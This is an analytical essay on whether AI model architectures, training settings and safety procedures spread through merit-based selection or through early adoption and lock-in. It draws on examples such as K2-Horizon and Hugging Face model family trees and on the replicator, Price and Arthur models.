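# Whether AI architectures and training practices spread by selection or by path-dependent lock-in

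## What spreads in AI development and how it is copied

AI developers build each new model largely from things that earlier models used, such as network designs, training settings and safety procedures. A practice is anything of this kind that developers can copy from one model or company to another. Some practices end up in almost every model, and others vanish within a year or two. The two main explanations are that a practice spreads because some property of it makes developers more likely to copy or keep it, or that it spreads because it was early and then became hard to abandon.

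K2-Horizon, a family of six language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, is a recent example of how much a new model inherits. The models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained numbers, or weights, and they range from 0.9 billion weights to 375 billion in the flagship. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the developers, the K2 Team, kept the transformer, a network design from 2017, along with refinements that other groups published up to 2023. For three of the six models, they took the number of layers, the width and the attention-head counts from Alibaba's Qwen3. The flagship and one other model use a mixture of experts, a design that also dates back to 2017, in which a router sends each piece of text through a few of many sub-networks. They follow the Chinese company DeepSeek's variant, which makes the sub-networks small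 and numerous and adds shared ones that process all the text. The team also used AdamW, an old rule for updating the weights.

The K2 Team also meant to copy DeepSeek's batch size, the amount of text a model reads between weight updates. DeepSeek-V3 used about 63 million tokens (words or pieces of words). On small models of three widths, the team compared a scaled-down version of that batch with one half the size. The smaller batch cut the training loss, a measure of prediction error, by 2.7 to 5.1 percent. On held-out text, the result improved by 1.1 percent at one width and 0.4 percent at another, and was very slightly worse at the third. The team then set the flagship's batch at 34 million tokens, about half of DeepSeek-V3's, so it tested this change before adopting it, though the evidence was thin. The flagship uses none of the genuinely new parts, which are a grouped way of rescaling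 numbers between layers, a mixture of experts inside the attention mechanism, and a new gate on that mechanism's output.

### The parts of a model and the steps of training

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token, multiplies it by a table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on a new list. K2-Horizon's 7-billion-parameter model has 36 layers and a list of 4,096 numbers per token. Between these steps, normalisation rescales the list to keep the numbers from growing too large. The usual version divides each number by the root mean square of the whole list, which caps each number's size at the square root of the list's length, here 64. The K2 Team splits the list into four groups and rescales each separately, which lowers the cap to 32.

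Attention is the part of a transformer layer that lets one token draw on others. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, give the standard form:

Attn(X) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Every token gets a query, a key and a value, which are the rows of Q, K and V. The model scores a token's query against the keys of the other tokens and divides the scores by the square root of d, the length of a key, to keep them in a workable range. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. A layer runs many of these computations, called heads, in parallel. In K2-Horizon's 7-billion-parameter model, 32 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, so the model stores a quarter as much about each earlier token as it would if every head had its own set. This inherited refinement is called grouped-query attention. After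 attention, a feed-forward sublayer processes each token on its own.

Training starts from random weights. In pretraining, the model predicts each token in a huge body of text, 15.1 trillion tokens for the flagship, from the tokens before it. An optimiser, such as AdamW, is the rule that turns the model's errors into small changes to the weights. Developers copy the optimiser and also its settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how large the changes are. Reinforcement learning comes later. The model acts in a setting such as a code sandbox or an exchange with a simulated user. A verifier then scores the outcome, and the update makes successful behaviour more likely.

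### Channels of copying

Papers convey ideas and equations well, but they often leave out training details and evidence that an idea works. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, had language models code 40 technical reports of open-weight models. Of these, 29 gave the number of training tokens and 12 gave the compute. Only two described the data mixture fully enough for somebody else to rebuild it, and that count is uncertain because the coders often disagreed on it. The reports made 73 claims of novelty in architecture or training, of which 19 were supported by a controlled comparison of runs with and without the new part and 34 had no comparison at all. No human has yet checked the coding, but if it is roughly right, developers who adopt an idea from such a report mostly have to trust that it works.

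Code libraries transmit designs exactly. Türkoğlu counts 48 language-model architectures added in 2025 to Hugging Face's transformers library, the best-known one for language models. In 39 of them, at least two of the three core blocks come from another model's code. The most common source is Llama, Meta's open model of 2023, which accounts for 80 of the library's 288 borrowed blocks. Qwen3's attention code, for example, differs from Llama's only by two added lines, two changed lines and an optional switch that is off by default. Some of this reuse comes from the library maintainers' practice, begun around 2024, of writing new models as edits of older ones, and Türkoğlu warns that the counts measure code reuse, not influence on design. Model code also doesn't show why anyone chose a block or how to train a model that contains it.

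A configuration file is smaller still, a short text listing the numbers that fix a model's shape. The settings that *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) gives for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B include 64 layers, a width of 5,120 and the entry "full_attention_interval=4", which puts standard attention in every fourth layer and a kind that needs less computation in the other 48. The K2 Team copied at this level when it used Qwen3's dimensions without the weights. A configuration file does not include the software that makes a model run fast. *Gathered, Not Admitted* lacked the fast routines for those 48 layers, so it ran them on plain reference code.

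Copying released weights transfers the most, because it includes everything training put into the model, documented or not. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a running catalogue of model designs, reports that Nous Research, an American developer, trained Qwen3.8-27B further and kept its 64-layer design. Developers who start from released weights also inherit the model's width, vocabulary and layer pattern, and changing any of these requires more training. Moonshot AI made such a change when it built Kimi K3.1 Pro from the weights of its Kimi K3, converting 24 attention layers to another form after pretraining. But weights do not show how to make a second model like the first. A developer can also copy a design without its weights. One German-English model in the same gallery uses the design of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano unchanged but was trained from scratch on 26.68 trillion tokens.

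Copied weights can also leave a trace. Li and colleagues found that a transformer with random, untrained weights already favours certain tokens, that the random starting weights determine which ones, and that the bias survives training. They can use this bias to tell apart two models that differ only in their starting weights. An outsider could in principle use it to check whether a "new" model began from somebody else's weights, but not whether it borrowed an idea.

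Training a model on another model's outputs transfers behaviour, including its style of answering, way of laying out reasoning, habits of refusal and mistakes. The network design isn't transferred, and the two models can have quite different designs. About 10 trillion tokens of *K2-Horizon*'s pretraining text are synthetic (produced by software), and the smallest model finishes its training by learning from several teacher models at once.

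Staff who change employers take unwritten know-how with them. During pretraining of the K2 Team's flagship model, the loss jumped near step 199,555 from about 0.9 to about 18, and restarts from the latest checkpoint kept hitting the same problem. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point. The team deliberately left an engineer to decide how far to go back. It published the episode, but much know-how of this kind probably spreads only when people change jobs. People don't reliably remember exact numbers, and they cannot lawfully take an employer's private code or data. This channel also leaves little public record, so its importance is hard to compare with that of the others.

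### Adoption, retention and abandonment

The word "spread" groups together several events. First adoption is a developer's first use of a practice. Retention is its reuse in the developer's next model, whether by decision or by default. Abandonment is its removal from a line of models that had it.

Ant Group's Ling models went through all of these within half a year. In April 2026, the successor to Ling 2.5 kept both of its predecessor's kinds of layer: Lightning Attention, which compresses earlier tokens into a state of fixed size, and multi-head latent attention, which stores a compact record of every earlier token. Raschka's entries show that by October the developers had replaced Lightning Attention with Kimi Delta Attention, a competing method of compression. They kept the latent attention and the April model's seven-to-one ratio of layers. Counting only "models that mix two kinds of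 attention" would therefore miss the change.

Developers can also abandon a practice only in part. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that Kimi K3's predecessor used softmax attention in every layer. Kimi K3 keeps it in 24 of its 93 layers. A practice can also outlast a product that used it. The page for *Mistral Large 3* (2025), a mixture-of-experts model from the French company Mistral AI, gives 31 October 2026 as the model's deprecation date. The trillion-weight model that Mistral released two days before that date is also a mixture of experts.

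A little arithmetic shows why the events need separate records. Let x be the share of developers who use a practice, r the fraction of users who retain it in their next model, and a the fraction of non-users who adopt it. The share in the next round of models is then

x′ = r·x + a·(1 − x)

and it settles at a / (a + 1 − r). With r = 0.95 and a = 0.05 it settles at one half. With r = 0.5 and a = 0.5 it settles at one half too. Hardly anyone ever moves in the first case, and in the second half of all developers switch sides each round. A survey at a single date cannot tell the two apart.

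### Counting a practice's share

The share depends on the unit of measurement. Multiplying the number of weights a model uses per token by the number of training tokens gives a rough measure of training compute. The figures in *K2-Horizon* give the following breakdown of pretraining across the six models.

| Practice | Share of the six models | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3's depth, width and head counts | 50% | 67% |
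| Grouped normalisation | 67% | 74% |
| Mixture of experts | 33% | 33% |
| Mixture of experts inside attention | 17% | 7% |
| Learning rate that falls along a cosine curve | 17% | 0.3% |

The contrast is sharpest in the last row. Only the smallest model uses the cosine schedule in pretraining, so the schedule accounts for one model in six and almost none of the compute. Its share could be much larger if measured by users, because the K2 Team built the smallest model for phones. If 90 percent of the family's users ran that model (an invented figure), the schedule's share by users would also be 90 percent.

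Counts by model also overstate how widely a design has spread when developers copy weights. Raschka has separate entries for Kimi K3, a derivative by the company Fireworks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro. All three contain Kimi Delta Attention, but they come from a single pretraining run. Compute is a better unit for measuring where developers risk a lot of money. For a safety procedure, the number of people who use the resulting models probably matters more. Both the library and the gallery leave out closed models whose makers do not publish the design, including some of the most widely used models.

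### The two accounts

Selection is change in the shares of competing practices because some property of a practice makes developers more likely to copy it or keep using it. That property may be quality, but it may also be that the practice takes only four lines of code or suits the chips a company already owns. On this account, Llama's blocks are widely used because developers kept adopting and retaining them for some property they had, such as working well, being open or being easy to extend. They would have done well even if they had arrived somewhat later. In the formula, a and r then depend on the practice and its surroundings, not on which practice came first.

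Lock-in occurs when adopters stay with a practice because they would lose more by leaving than they would gain from a rival. The order of events matters because an early practice attracts supporting software and each new user makes it more worth adopting (economists call this increasing returns), so r rises with the practice's age whatever its merit. Examples of supporting software are easy to find. Mistral AI's announcement, *Mistral 3*, describes NVIDIA's integration of attention and expert routines for Mistral Large 3. Mistral AI's model card for a later model, *Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603*, gives instructions for running it with a ready-made routine for latent attention. A newer design may have to wait for such software. But engineers also write fast routines for designs they think are good, so the software's existence is consistent with both selection and lock-in.

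Selection and lock-in can both fit the same history yet predict different futures. Under selection, the future of grouped normalisation depends on whether it keeps large training runs stable more cheaply than the alternatives. If it does, ordinary normalisation should become less common once enough developers have seen the advantage. Under lock-in, developers may keep using the ordinary version even though the grouped one is better, until the gain outweighs the effort of adopting new routines and retuning. The stakes are higher for safety procedures. Under selection, a procedure that costs its user money and brings no advantage should become less common as rivals copy the cheaper recipe without it. Under lock-in, it could last if enough developers adopted it early and built their tools and their customers' expectations around it. A weak procedure adopted early could last in the same way.

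## Spread by selection

Selection requires that developers use different practices at the same time (variation), that their new models resemble the ones they copied from (inheritance), and that they copy or keep some practices more often than others because of those practices' properties (differential copying). AI development meets some of these conditions more fully than others.

Newer practices vary widely. The K2-Horizon family contains two kinds of normalisation, and the Ling models switched between competing compression methods. Older practices vary less. For example, all six K2-Horizon models are transformers, so comparing them cannot show how a transformer would perform against another architecture.

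Developers can copy code very faithfully, but much else about a model is hard to copy. Most new architectures in Hugging Face's library reuse another model's code, whereas technical reports rarely describe a data mixture well enough for someone else to rebuild it, as Türkoğlu found. A developer who hears that a rival's mixture works well has to reinvent it, and the new version may lack whatever made the original good. Improvements in data mixtures therefore don't easily accumulate through copying, at least between companies.

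Differential copying is the hardest condition to establish, because a practice can spread for reasons unrelated to the practice itself. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates this with a sieve full of balls, in which the smallest balls all happen to be green. Green balls collect at the bottom, but they fall through because they are small. Some of Llama's much-borrowed blocks may have spread in the same way, through what biologists call hitchhiking. Because Llama was popular and open, even a mediocre block would have been copied widely along with the better blocks around it.

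### The replicator rule

The fitness of a practice is the expected rate at which developers copy and keep it in a given environment. Suppose practice A has a share x of all models and its rival B has the rest. Let w_A be the average number of models in the next generation that take A from one of today's A models, counting the same developer's own next model, and define w_B in the same way. The replicator rule then gives A's next share:

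x′ = x · w_A / w̄, where w̄ = x · w_A + (1 − x) · w_B

Here w̄ is the average fitness of all models, and A's share grows whenever w_A exceeds w̄. Under the replicator rule, every new use of a practice comes from an existing one, so a rare practice spreads slowly at first. In the earlier formula, non-users adopted a practice at a fixed rate however many users it had. If the two fitnesses stay constant, the fitter practice eventually takes over completely.

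The calculation is easiest with odds, x / (1 − x), because each generation multiplies the odds by w_A / w_B. Suppose A starts at 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99, and developers copy it 1.5 times as often as B. Its share reaches 7 percent after five generations and one half after about 11.3. Assuming a generation lasts six months, reaching one half takes a little under six years. With an advantage of 1.05, it would take 94 generations, or 47 years.

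Selection could take a practice from 1 percent to half of all models in two years, or four such generations, only if developers copied it more than three times as often as its rival. A small gain in quality could produce that ratio only if developers react strongly to small gains, for example because most of them copy whichever model currently scores best.

The rule also describes only averages. If a single model uses the new practice and its number of copies follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5, the practice has about a 42 percent chance of dying out, despite its advantage. Random change in shares due to who happens to copy whom is called drift, and it matters most when few models use a practice. The rule also changes if fitness depends on popularity, which makes selection more like lock-in.

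### The Price equation

Many practices are a matter of degree, such as the size of a batch or the length of the documentation. The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, covers these as well. Let z be some measurable trait of a model and w its number of direct descendants. The change in the average trait from one generation to the next is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

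The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when models with more of the trait have more descendants. Dividing it by average fitness gives the part of the change that comes from differential copying. The other term gives the part that comes from alterations during copying. In that term, Δz is the difference in the trait between a model's average descendant and the model itself, and E is the average over all models, weighted by their numbers of descendants. If copying is exact, this term is zero, and for a practice that a model either has or lacks (z is 1 or 0), the equation reduces to the replicator rule.

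In a hypothetical example, four models have model cards, the documents that describe a model's uses, performance and risks. Two have eight-page cards and three descendants each, and two have four-page cards and one descendant each. Average fitness is 2 and the average card is 6 pages long. The covariance between fitness and card length is 2, so differential copying adds 2 / 2 = 1 page. But if developers write each descendant a card half as long as its parent's, this shortening contributes −7 / 2 = −3.5 pages. The average card in the next generation is therefore 6 + 1 − 3.5 = 3.5 pages long, shorter than before even though models with long cards had three times as many descendants.

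The numbers of descendants in this example are invented, but the halving comes from Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), who found in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* that a parent's model card is on average roughly twice as long as its child's.

The Price equation is an identity, so it holds for any population of parents and descendants, whatever the causes at work. A positive covariance between a trait and copying does not prove that the trait caused the extra copying, because hitchhiking also produces one.

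### Family trees of 1.86 million models

Laufer and colleagues collected the metadata of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public store of models, along with the model cards that 67 percent of them had. Uploaders can tag a model with its parent, and the team used these tags to build family trees. The tags distinguish fine-tuning (training the parent's weights further), quantization (storing them at lower precision), adapters (small sets of added weights) and merges of several parents. The tree of IBM's granite-3.1, for instance, contains 147 models in five generations. IBM's model has 18 children, five fine-tunes and 13 quantizations, and only two of the 18 have children of their own.

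The team measured inheritance across fine-tuning links only, by comparing the terms in the models' metadata and giving more weight to rare terms. Relatives were much more alike than random pairs. Siblings also resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, whereas random changes would produce the opposite. If a parent has 20 tags and each child changes two at random, each child shares 18 tags with the parent, but two siblings share only about 16. So the people who fine-tune a model must tend to make the same changes.

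Those changes were frequent. Of 320,065 parent-child pairs, 14.98 percent had different licences, and the model's task differed in 23 percent of pairs. The changes also mostly went in one direction. The 20 most common licences could be ranked so that 84 percent of the switches went down the ranking, typically from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, which requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the agreement, was most often replaced by the permissive Apache 2.0 and MIT licences. Fine-tuned models listed fewer languages than their parents and tended towards English. About 30 percent of derivative models had model cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated".

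Laufer and colleagues call these trends "drifts", by which they mean change in a consistent direction rather than random change. They suggest that market demand and developers' habits cause it. In terms of the Price equation, comparing parent models with their children measures change during copying. It doesn't show whether models with permissive licences also have more descendants.

That reading treats the model as the thing that reproduces. But using the Apache licence is also a practice, and an uploader who replaces Gemma's licence with it has switched from one practice to another. If the practice is what reproduces, the same switches are evidence that Apache has a high rate of adoption, at least among people who fine-tune models with other licences.

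The study therefore provides evidence about practices, but only the few that metadata and model cards record, mainly licensing and documentation. The team left the configuration files, which would give the number of layers and attention heads, to future work. Even with those files, the number of derivatives would reveal little about which network designs developers prefer, because fine-tuning normally keeps the parent's design. The data also depend on what uploaders chose to log. Two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 count as separate families, and a change to Hugging Face's upload forms can look like a change in the models.

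### Population genetics for merged and retrained models

Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, applies the mathematics of population genetics to models that learn from other models or that developers merge by averaging their weights. Gilestro, a biologist at Imperial College London, begins with a simulation in which a model's knowledge is a set of items, each with a frequency. A child model learns from n samples of its parent's output. A rare item may be missing from the sample by bad luck, and then the child never learns it. Diversity, H, is the chance that two randomly drawn items differ, and on average it shrinks as

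H_t = H₀ · (1 − 1/n)^t

where t is the number of generations. This is the standard biological model of drift, called the Wright-Fisher process. If a developer adds m real examples in each generation, and m is small compared with n, diversity settles at about 2m / (2m + 1) of the diversity in the real data. One real example keeps two thirds of it and ten keep 95 percent, however large the rest of the training set is.

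The formula describes knowledge inside weights, but it would also apply to practices if developers copied each other at random. If 20 developers each copied a randomly chosen predecessor, the diversity of practices would fall by 5 percent per generation and halve in about 14 generations. In a field that small, one practice could become dominant without being better than the others at anything, so its dominance alone is weak evidence of selection.

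Gilestro also ran a population of real language models for six generations. Three lines started from the same model of 1.5 billion weights, and each learned one new skill per generation. Lines that never merged ended with an average accuracy of 0.796 across the six skills. When every line had to merge with another line of its own generation each time, accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Merging with the line's own ancestor from three generations back gave an accuracy of 0.66.

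No line died out in these runs, so the population had variation and inheritance, but no line was copied more than another. Gilestro then added selection by replacing the worst line after each generation with a copy of the best. The average improved sooner, but the lines that never merged finished at 0.804, almost the same as without selection. This is probably because all lines eventually learned every skill and the small set of added weights holding the skills had limited capacity. The experiment used three training seeds and one base model. Gilestro discloses that AI models wrote the code, ran the experiments under his direction and drafted the text.

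Gilestro also ran experiments on why merging fails. Two models merged badly when they had learned to answer the same kind of question in conflicting ways, such as "yes/no" in one and "1/2" in the other. Long separate training on different tasks did not cause this problem. Gilestro concludes that models mainly inherit conventions, meaning ways of answering a class of questions.

A convention of this kind is a behaviour of a model, whereas most practices are things developers do, and developers rarely average practices. The K2 Team combined layer counts from Qwen3 with the expert design from DeepSeek without weakening either. Averaging two models' weights, however, can weaken a skill that only one of them has. It might also weaken a habit of refusing dangerous requests if only one model had learned it, though Gilestro did not test that. His results are therefore more useful for predicting what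 happens to trained behaviour, including behaviour from safety training, than for predicting which optimiser developers will use.

### Practices, model lines and companies

Selection can act on single practices, whole model lines or companies. An engineer who takes one normalisation method from a rival's paper selects a practice. People who fine-tune a popular model select a line, including every practice in it. When one company grows and another closes, the shares of the practices they use change even if no engineer copies anything.

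Philosophers of biology distinguish the replicator, the thing copied, from the interactor, the thing that succeeds or fails in its environment. Dollimore uses this distinction to defend evolutionary accounts of organisations, provided they specify the mechanism of inheritance. For AI, the practice is the replicator, and the interactor can be a training run, a finished model or a company.

Selection within companies and selection between companies can have opposite effects. Suppose two companies have ten models each, and a testing procedure is used for eight models at the first and two at the second, or 50 percent overall. Engineers at both companies then start dropping the procedure, and its share falls to 70 percent at the first company and 10 percent at the second. Meanwhile, the first company attracts more customers and expands to 30 models, while the second stays at ten. The procedure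 is now used for 22 of 40 models, or 55 percent, so its overall share has risen even though its share within each company has fallen.

The level also determines who does the selecting. Engineers compare practices directly by benchmark scores and training costs, sometimes in runs that differ in a single setting. Users choose between finished models based on answers, price and speed, and hardly any know which optimiser was used in training. Investors choose between companies. The less directly people choose a practice, the more easily it can spread by hitchhiking on the success of other practices, so a company's success is poor evidence for any one of its training settings. Users' choices have more influence on practices whose effects they notice, such as training a model to refuse certain requests.

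### Fitness without quality

A practice can spread faster than a better rival if it is easier to try. Imagine that one new optimiser saves 2 percent of training compute and takes an afternoon to install, while another saves 10 percent but needs a month of retuning. If 40 percent of developers try the first and half of those keep it, 20 percent adopt it. If 5 percent try the second and 80 percent of those keep it, only 4 percent adopt it, so the weaker optimiser spreads five times as fast. The economist Armen Alchian drew the same distinction for business behaviour in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), where he argued that how common a behaviour is depends both on how likely somebody is to try it and on how likely it is to survive once tried.

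Automatically generated model cards seem to be a real case of text that spreads whether or not it helps a reader. Laufer and colleagues think the text is a by-product of the software people use for fine-tuning. A short card may be good enough when the parent's full card is one click away, but the frequency of short cards is not evidence that they inform readers better. The most used model on a platform can also differ from the most copied one. The most downloaded model here detects explicit images, whereas the image generator FLUX.1-dev has the most children.

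Fitness is also relative, so a practice only has to beat the alternatives that developers try. Alchian compares business to a race in which the fastest runner wins even if everybody is loafing.

The standard of comparison matters just as much. In one of Gilestro's simulations, 60 agents evolved for 80 generations. When selection rewarded agreement with the other agents instead of correct answers, they converged on a confident but wrong consensus. Gilestro notes that this outcome follows directly from the rule he set, but people who run a population of models also set the rule, and selection improves whatever that rule measures.

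On this account, the practices most likely to survive take few resources to try and to keep, and quickly show a gain on a measure that developers already watch. Practices that mainly benefit outsiders, or that take years to show a benefit, are at a disadvantage. The argument that competition removes costly safety measures starts from this disadvantage.

### Do engineers need selection?

One objection is that engineers read papers, run tests and pick what works, so their judgement would explain why practices spread and selection would add nothing to the explanation. The K2 Team, for example, chose its batch size without waiting for companies with bad ones to fail.

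Alchian replies that foresight is enough to produce well-adapted behaviour but isn't necessary for it. He imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still driving, and an observer might think them wise. If the petrol moves to another road, the pattern of travel changes although no traveller has changed course. His business example is closer to AI. Suppose wages rise and every employer truthfully says he hasn't adjusted his workforce. Firms that happened to use less labour now have lower costs than the others and are more likely to survive, so the average firm ends up using less labour.

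Alchian thought that people face too much uncertainty to know which action will turn out best, so they imitate whatever successful firms seem to have in common rather than act at random. In his scheme, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection. Some innovations arise when a firm copies a rival imperfectly and the mistake turns out to help.

He also warned against inferring skill from survival. In an example he took from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years of eight-hour days, about a hundred pairs are still playing. Similarly, a training setting's survival through ten generations of models is little evidence that it works well unless we know how many other settings started out with it.

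*One analogy can hide another*, a 2009 article on the origins of Alchian's argument, reports that evolutionary economists credit him with reviving their approach, while mainstream economists value him for defending the assumption that firms maximise profit. These opposed camps can both claim the argument because selection can leave behind firms that look as if they had planned well.

Alchian's argument fits AI companies only in part. It relies on loss-making firms disappearing, but an AI company whose investors cover its losses can keep an unprofitable practice for years. AI developers can also run better trials than most businesses. Alchian thought that trial and error leads to the best action only if people can tell success from failure and every step on the way is an improvement. Otherwise they can get stuck on an option that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Small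 training runs partly meet the first condition by helping developers tell success from failure, so foresight probably explains more about batch sizes than about company commitments, which can't be tested quickly. Small runs help less with the second condition, because a new design may perform worse than the old one until developers retune everything around it.

Research on cultural evolution gives a different reply, which I find no reason to treat as a rival to Alchian's.

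Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson distinguish guided variation, in which people deliberately improve a practice before passing it on, from biased transmission, in which they choose between existing practices. Both involve judgement, and both fit in the Price equation. An engineer who improves an inherited batch size contributes to the term for alteration during copying, while one who picks DeepSeek's expert design over another contributes to the covariance term.

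The dispute is then about how much change came from well-aimed improvements. If nearly all of it did, selection between practices would explain little. The frequent, one-way licence changes on Hugging Face suggest that deliberate or habitual alteration explains much of the change there. For architecture and training, the published evidence of foresight is weaker because many of the novelty claims in Türkoğlu's sample lacked a controlled comparison, though companies may have tests that they never publish.

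### Penrose's criticism

The economist Edith Penrose criticized Alchian's argument in a 1952 article on biological analogies in the theory of the firm. According to Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, she accepted that analogies can make a dull analysis more vivid, but argued that they can explain something only if there is some reason to believe that the two processes have enough in common. She thought the analogy between firms and organisms fails this test because people in firms act on purpose. Treating innovation as chance mutation leaves out the businessman's search for profit, and so leaves the innovation unexplained.

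This is a fair complaint about the replicator rule, which describes how the shares of existing practices change but doesn't explain why the K2 Team thought of splitting a list of numbers into four groups. The complaint applies less to the Price equation, which can include purposeful changes but doesn't explain them either. Explaining where new practices come from requires studying what engineers were trying to do.

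Penrose also objected on political grounds, writing that biological analogies give the growth of firms an "aura of 'naturalness'" and divert attention from human decisions, ethics and public policy. Levallois connects this objection with her dislike of social Darwinism, the use of evolutionary ideas to justify the success of the powerful, but admits having no direct evidence that her circumstances dictated her view. Penrose later became friendlier to evolutionary economics and praised its growth.

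Her political point applies to AI even if the mathematics of selection is sound. A safety procedure might disappear because models without it sell better. It would be accurate to say that the procedure had low fitness, but that would leave out the managers who set the budget, the customers who bought the cheaper model and the government that could have required the procedure but did not.

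## Spread by early adoption and lock-in

Drift is one way for a practice to become dominant by chance alone. The Pólya urn, a jar that starts with one red ball and one blue ball, illustrates another. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with a new ball of the same colour, and keeps repeating this. The first draw moves the red share from one half to either two thirds or one third. By the hundredth draw, a new ball moves it by less than one percentage point, so the share gradually settles. It is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, so in one urn out of five, one colour ends up with more than 90 percent of the balls, even though neither colour has any advantage.

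AI practices would spread like colors in a Pólya urn if each new model copied a randomly chosen earlier one. Old models stay available for copying, so the chance results of the first few draws have a lasting effect. These early draws matter most because they change the odds of all the later ones, although the urn's contents depend only on how many times each color was drawn, not on the order. Under drift in the Wright-Fisher process, by contrast, each generation replaces the last, so shares keep changing at random until one variant takes over.

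Near-total dominance usually requires popularity to raise a practice's chances of further adoption more than proportionally. Suppose an urn holds balls of different colours, and a colour with 60 percent of the balls has a 69 percent chance of gaining the next one. The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, cites a theorem that under this kind of unbounded feedback, one colour's share is certain to approach 100 percent, but nobody can know in advance which colour it will be.

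### Arthur's model of two technologies

People drawing balls have no reason to favour the common colour, but developers may have a reason to favour a common practice. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, worked out what happens when each adopter makes a technology more valuable to the next. In his model, people replace worn-out equipment one at a time. Each person chooses technology A or technology B, knows exactly what both currently offer, and keeps the choice for good. Half of them, the R-agents, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-agents, prefer B. If n_A people have already adopted A and n_B have adopted B, the payoffs are:

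| Choice | Payoff to an R-agent | Payoff to an S-agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | a_R + r·n_A | a_S + s·n_A |
| B | b_R + r·n_B | b_S + s·n_B |

Here a_R is the value of A to an R-agent if nobody else used it, and r is the value each earlier user adds. The other letters are defined the same way. An outside observer knows all these numbers but not the order in which people arrive, so to the observer each new arrival is equally likely to be an R-agent or an S-agent.

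At first everyone follows their natural preference, and A's lead over B goes up or down by one as if by the toss of a coin. An S-agent abandons B for A when

a_S + s·n_A > b_S + s·n_B, which means n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S) / s

Suppose S-agents value B 10 points more than A, R-agents value A 10 points more than B, and each earlier user of an option adds 0.5 points to its value. The barrier is then a lead of 10 / 0.5 = 20 users. Once A's lead passes 20, both groups choose A, and the lead can only grow. The same happens for B if its lead passes 20.

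A random walk takes an average of 20² = 400 steps to get 20 away from its starting point. With 400 adopters and a lead of 20, A has 210 users and B has 190. The contest is effectively over, although most people would see shares of 52.5 and 47.5 percent as a tie. After another 100 adoptions, all of A, its lead is 120. That lead is worth 60 points to an S-agent, so B would need a subsidy of more than 50 points to persuade that agent to choose it.

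Preferences still affect the odds. If R-agents preferred A by 15 points instead of 10, they would defect only when B led by more than 30. A would then win with a probability of 30 / (20 + 30), or 60 percent, and would still lose 40 percent of the time despite its supporters' stronger preference. Arthur's observer can calculate these odds but cannot tell which technology will win in a given case.

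Lock-in depends on how returns change with adoption. If earlier users add nothing, both technologies approach equal shares. If a technology gets worse as more people use it, as when hydroelectric power runs out of good dam sites, people turn to the less popular one, and the shares stay balanced. Returns can also rise for a while and then level off, in which case, Arthur notes, the two technologies can share the market. For example, if users after the sixteenth add no value, earlier users can add at most 8 points, which is never enough to overcome a preference gap of 10. This exception is important for AI, where many benefits of popularity have a ceiling.

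Arthur thought the most common real case didn't quite fit any of these models. People adopt a technology because it suits current conditions, and by the time those change, users and supporting machinery have adapted to it. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. An AI practice that developers chose to suit the chips or text lengths of 2020 could outlast those conditions in the same way, even if chance played no part in its initial adoption.

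### When lock-in fails and what breaks it

Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010), in *Competing Technologies*, simulated Arthur's model with 10,000 adopters, a preference gap of 0.6 and a value of 0.01 per earlier user, which puts the barrier at a lead of 60 users. All ten runs tended towards lock-in, though not always before the last adopter had chosen. With the value of each earlier user halved, lock-in often did not occur. By Arthur's formula, this change doubles the barrier to 120, which a random walk takes 14,400 steps on average to reach, more than the 10,000 adopters in the simulation.

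Hugging Face's library gained 48 language-model architectures in 2025. Chance could produce lock-in within about that many adoptions only if the barrier were around 7, which means each earlier user would have to add at least a seventh of the preference gap. Either the returns to adoption in AI are steep, or most of its dominant practices did not win by a random walk of this kind.

Lock-in also becomes rare when adopters are unsure which technology is ahead. In another simulation, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar assumed that adopters cannot perceive a lead smaller than 5 percent of the market and follow their own preference until they can. Lock-in disappeared in nine runs out of ten. A lead of 60 is more than 5 percent only while there are fewer than 1,200 adopters, so lock-in that doesn't happen early probably won't happen at all. The results were similar when adopters abandoned their preferred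 technology only for an expected gain of at least 5 percent.

The assumption about perception fits AI only partly. Developers can notice that an attention design runs fast on their chips without knowing its market share. But many probably want a clear gain before they abandon a design they know.

The researchers tested whether a better product could break lock-in by simulating a breakthrough in B after A had captured two thirds of a market of more than 2,000 adopters. They multiplied B's natural appeal by ten for both kinds of agent and divided A's by ten, and A still won every time. At a lead of 1,000, A's extra users are worth 10 points to the next adopter, while even after the breakthrough B's natural advantage is at most about 8. B took over only when the researchers changed the numbers by a further factor of ten, and in one large simulated market the two technologies returned to balance.

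Changing how much agents benefited from other users was sometimes more effective. When S-agents stopped benefiting from other users, the market tended to return to balance. In another version, the value of each additional user depended on the technology, not the agent. Halving that value for A immediately turned lock-in to A into lock-in to B. With two thirds of the market, A has twice as many users as B, so halving the value of each of A's users cancels that advantage. In AI, a compiler that made any attention design run fast without hand-tuned software would have a similar effect, because a popular design would lose much of the benefit of its popularity.

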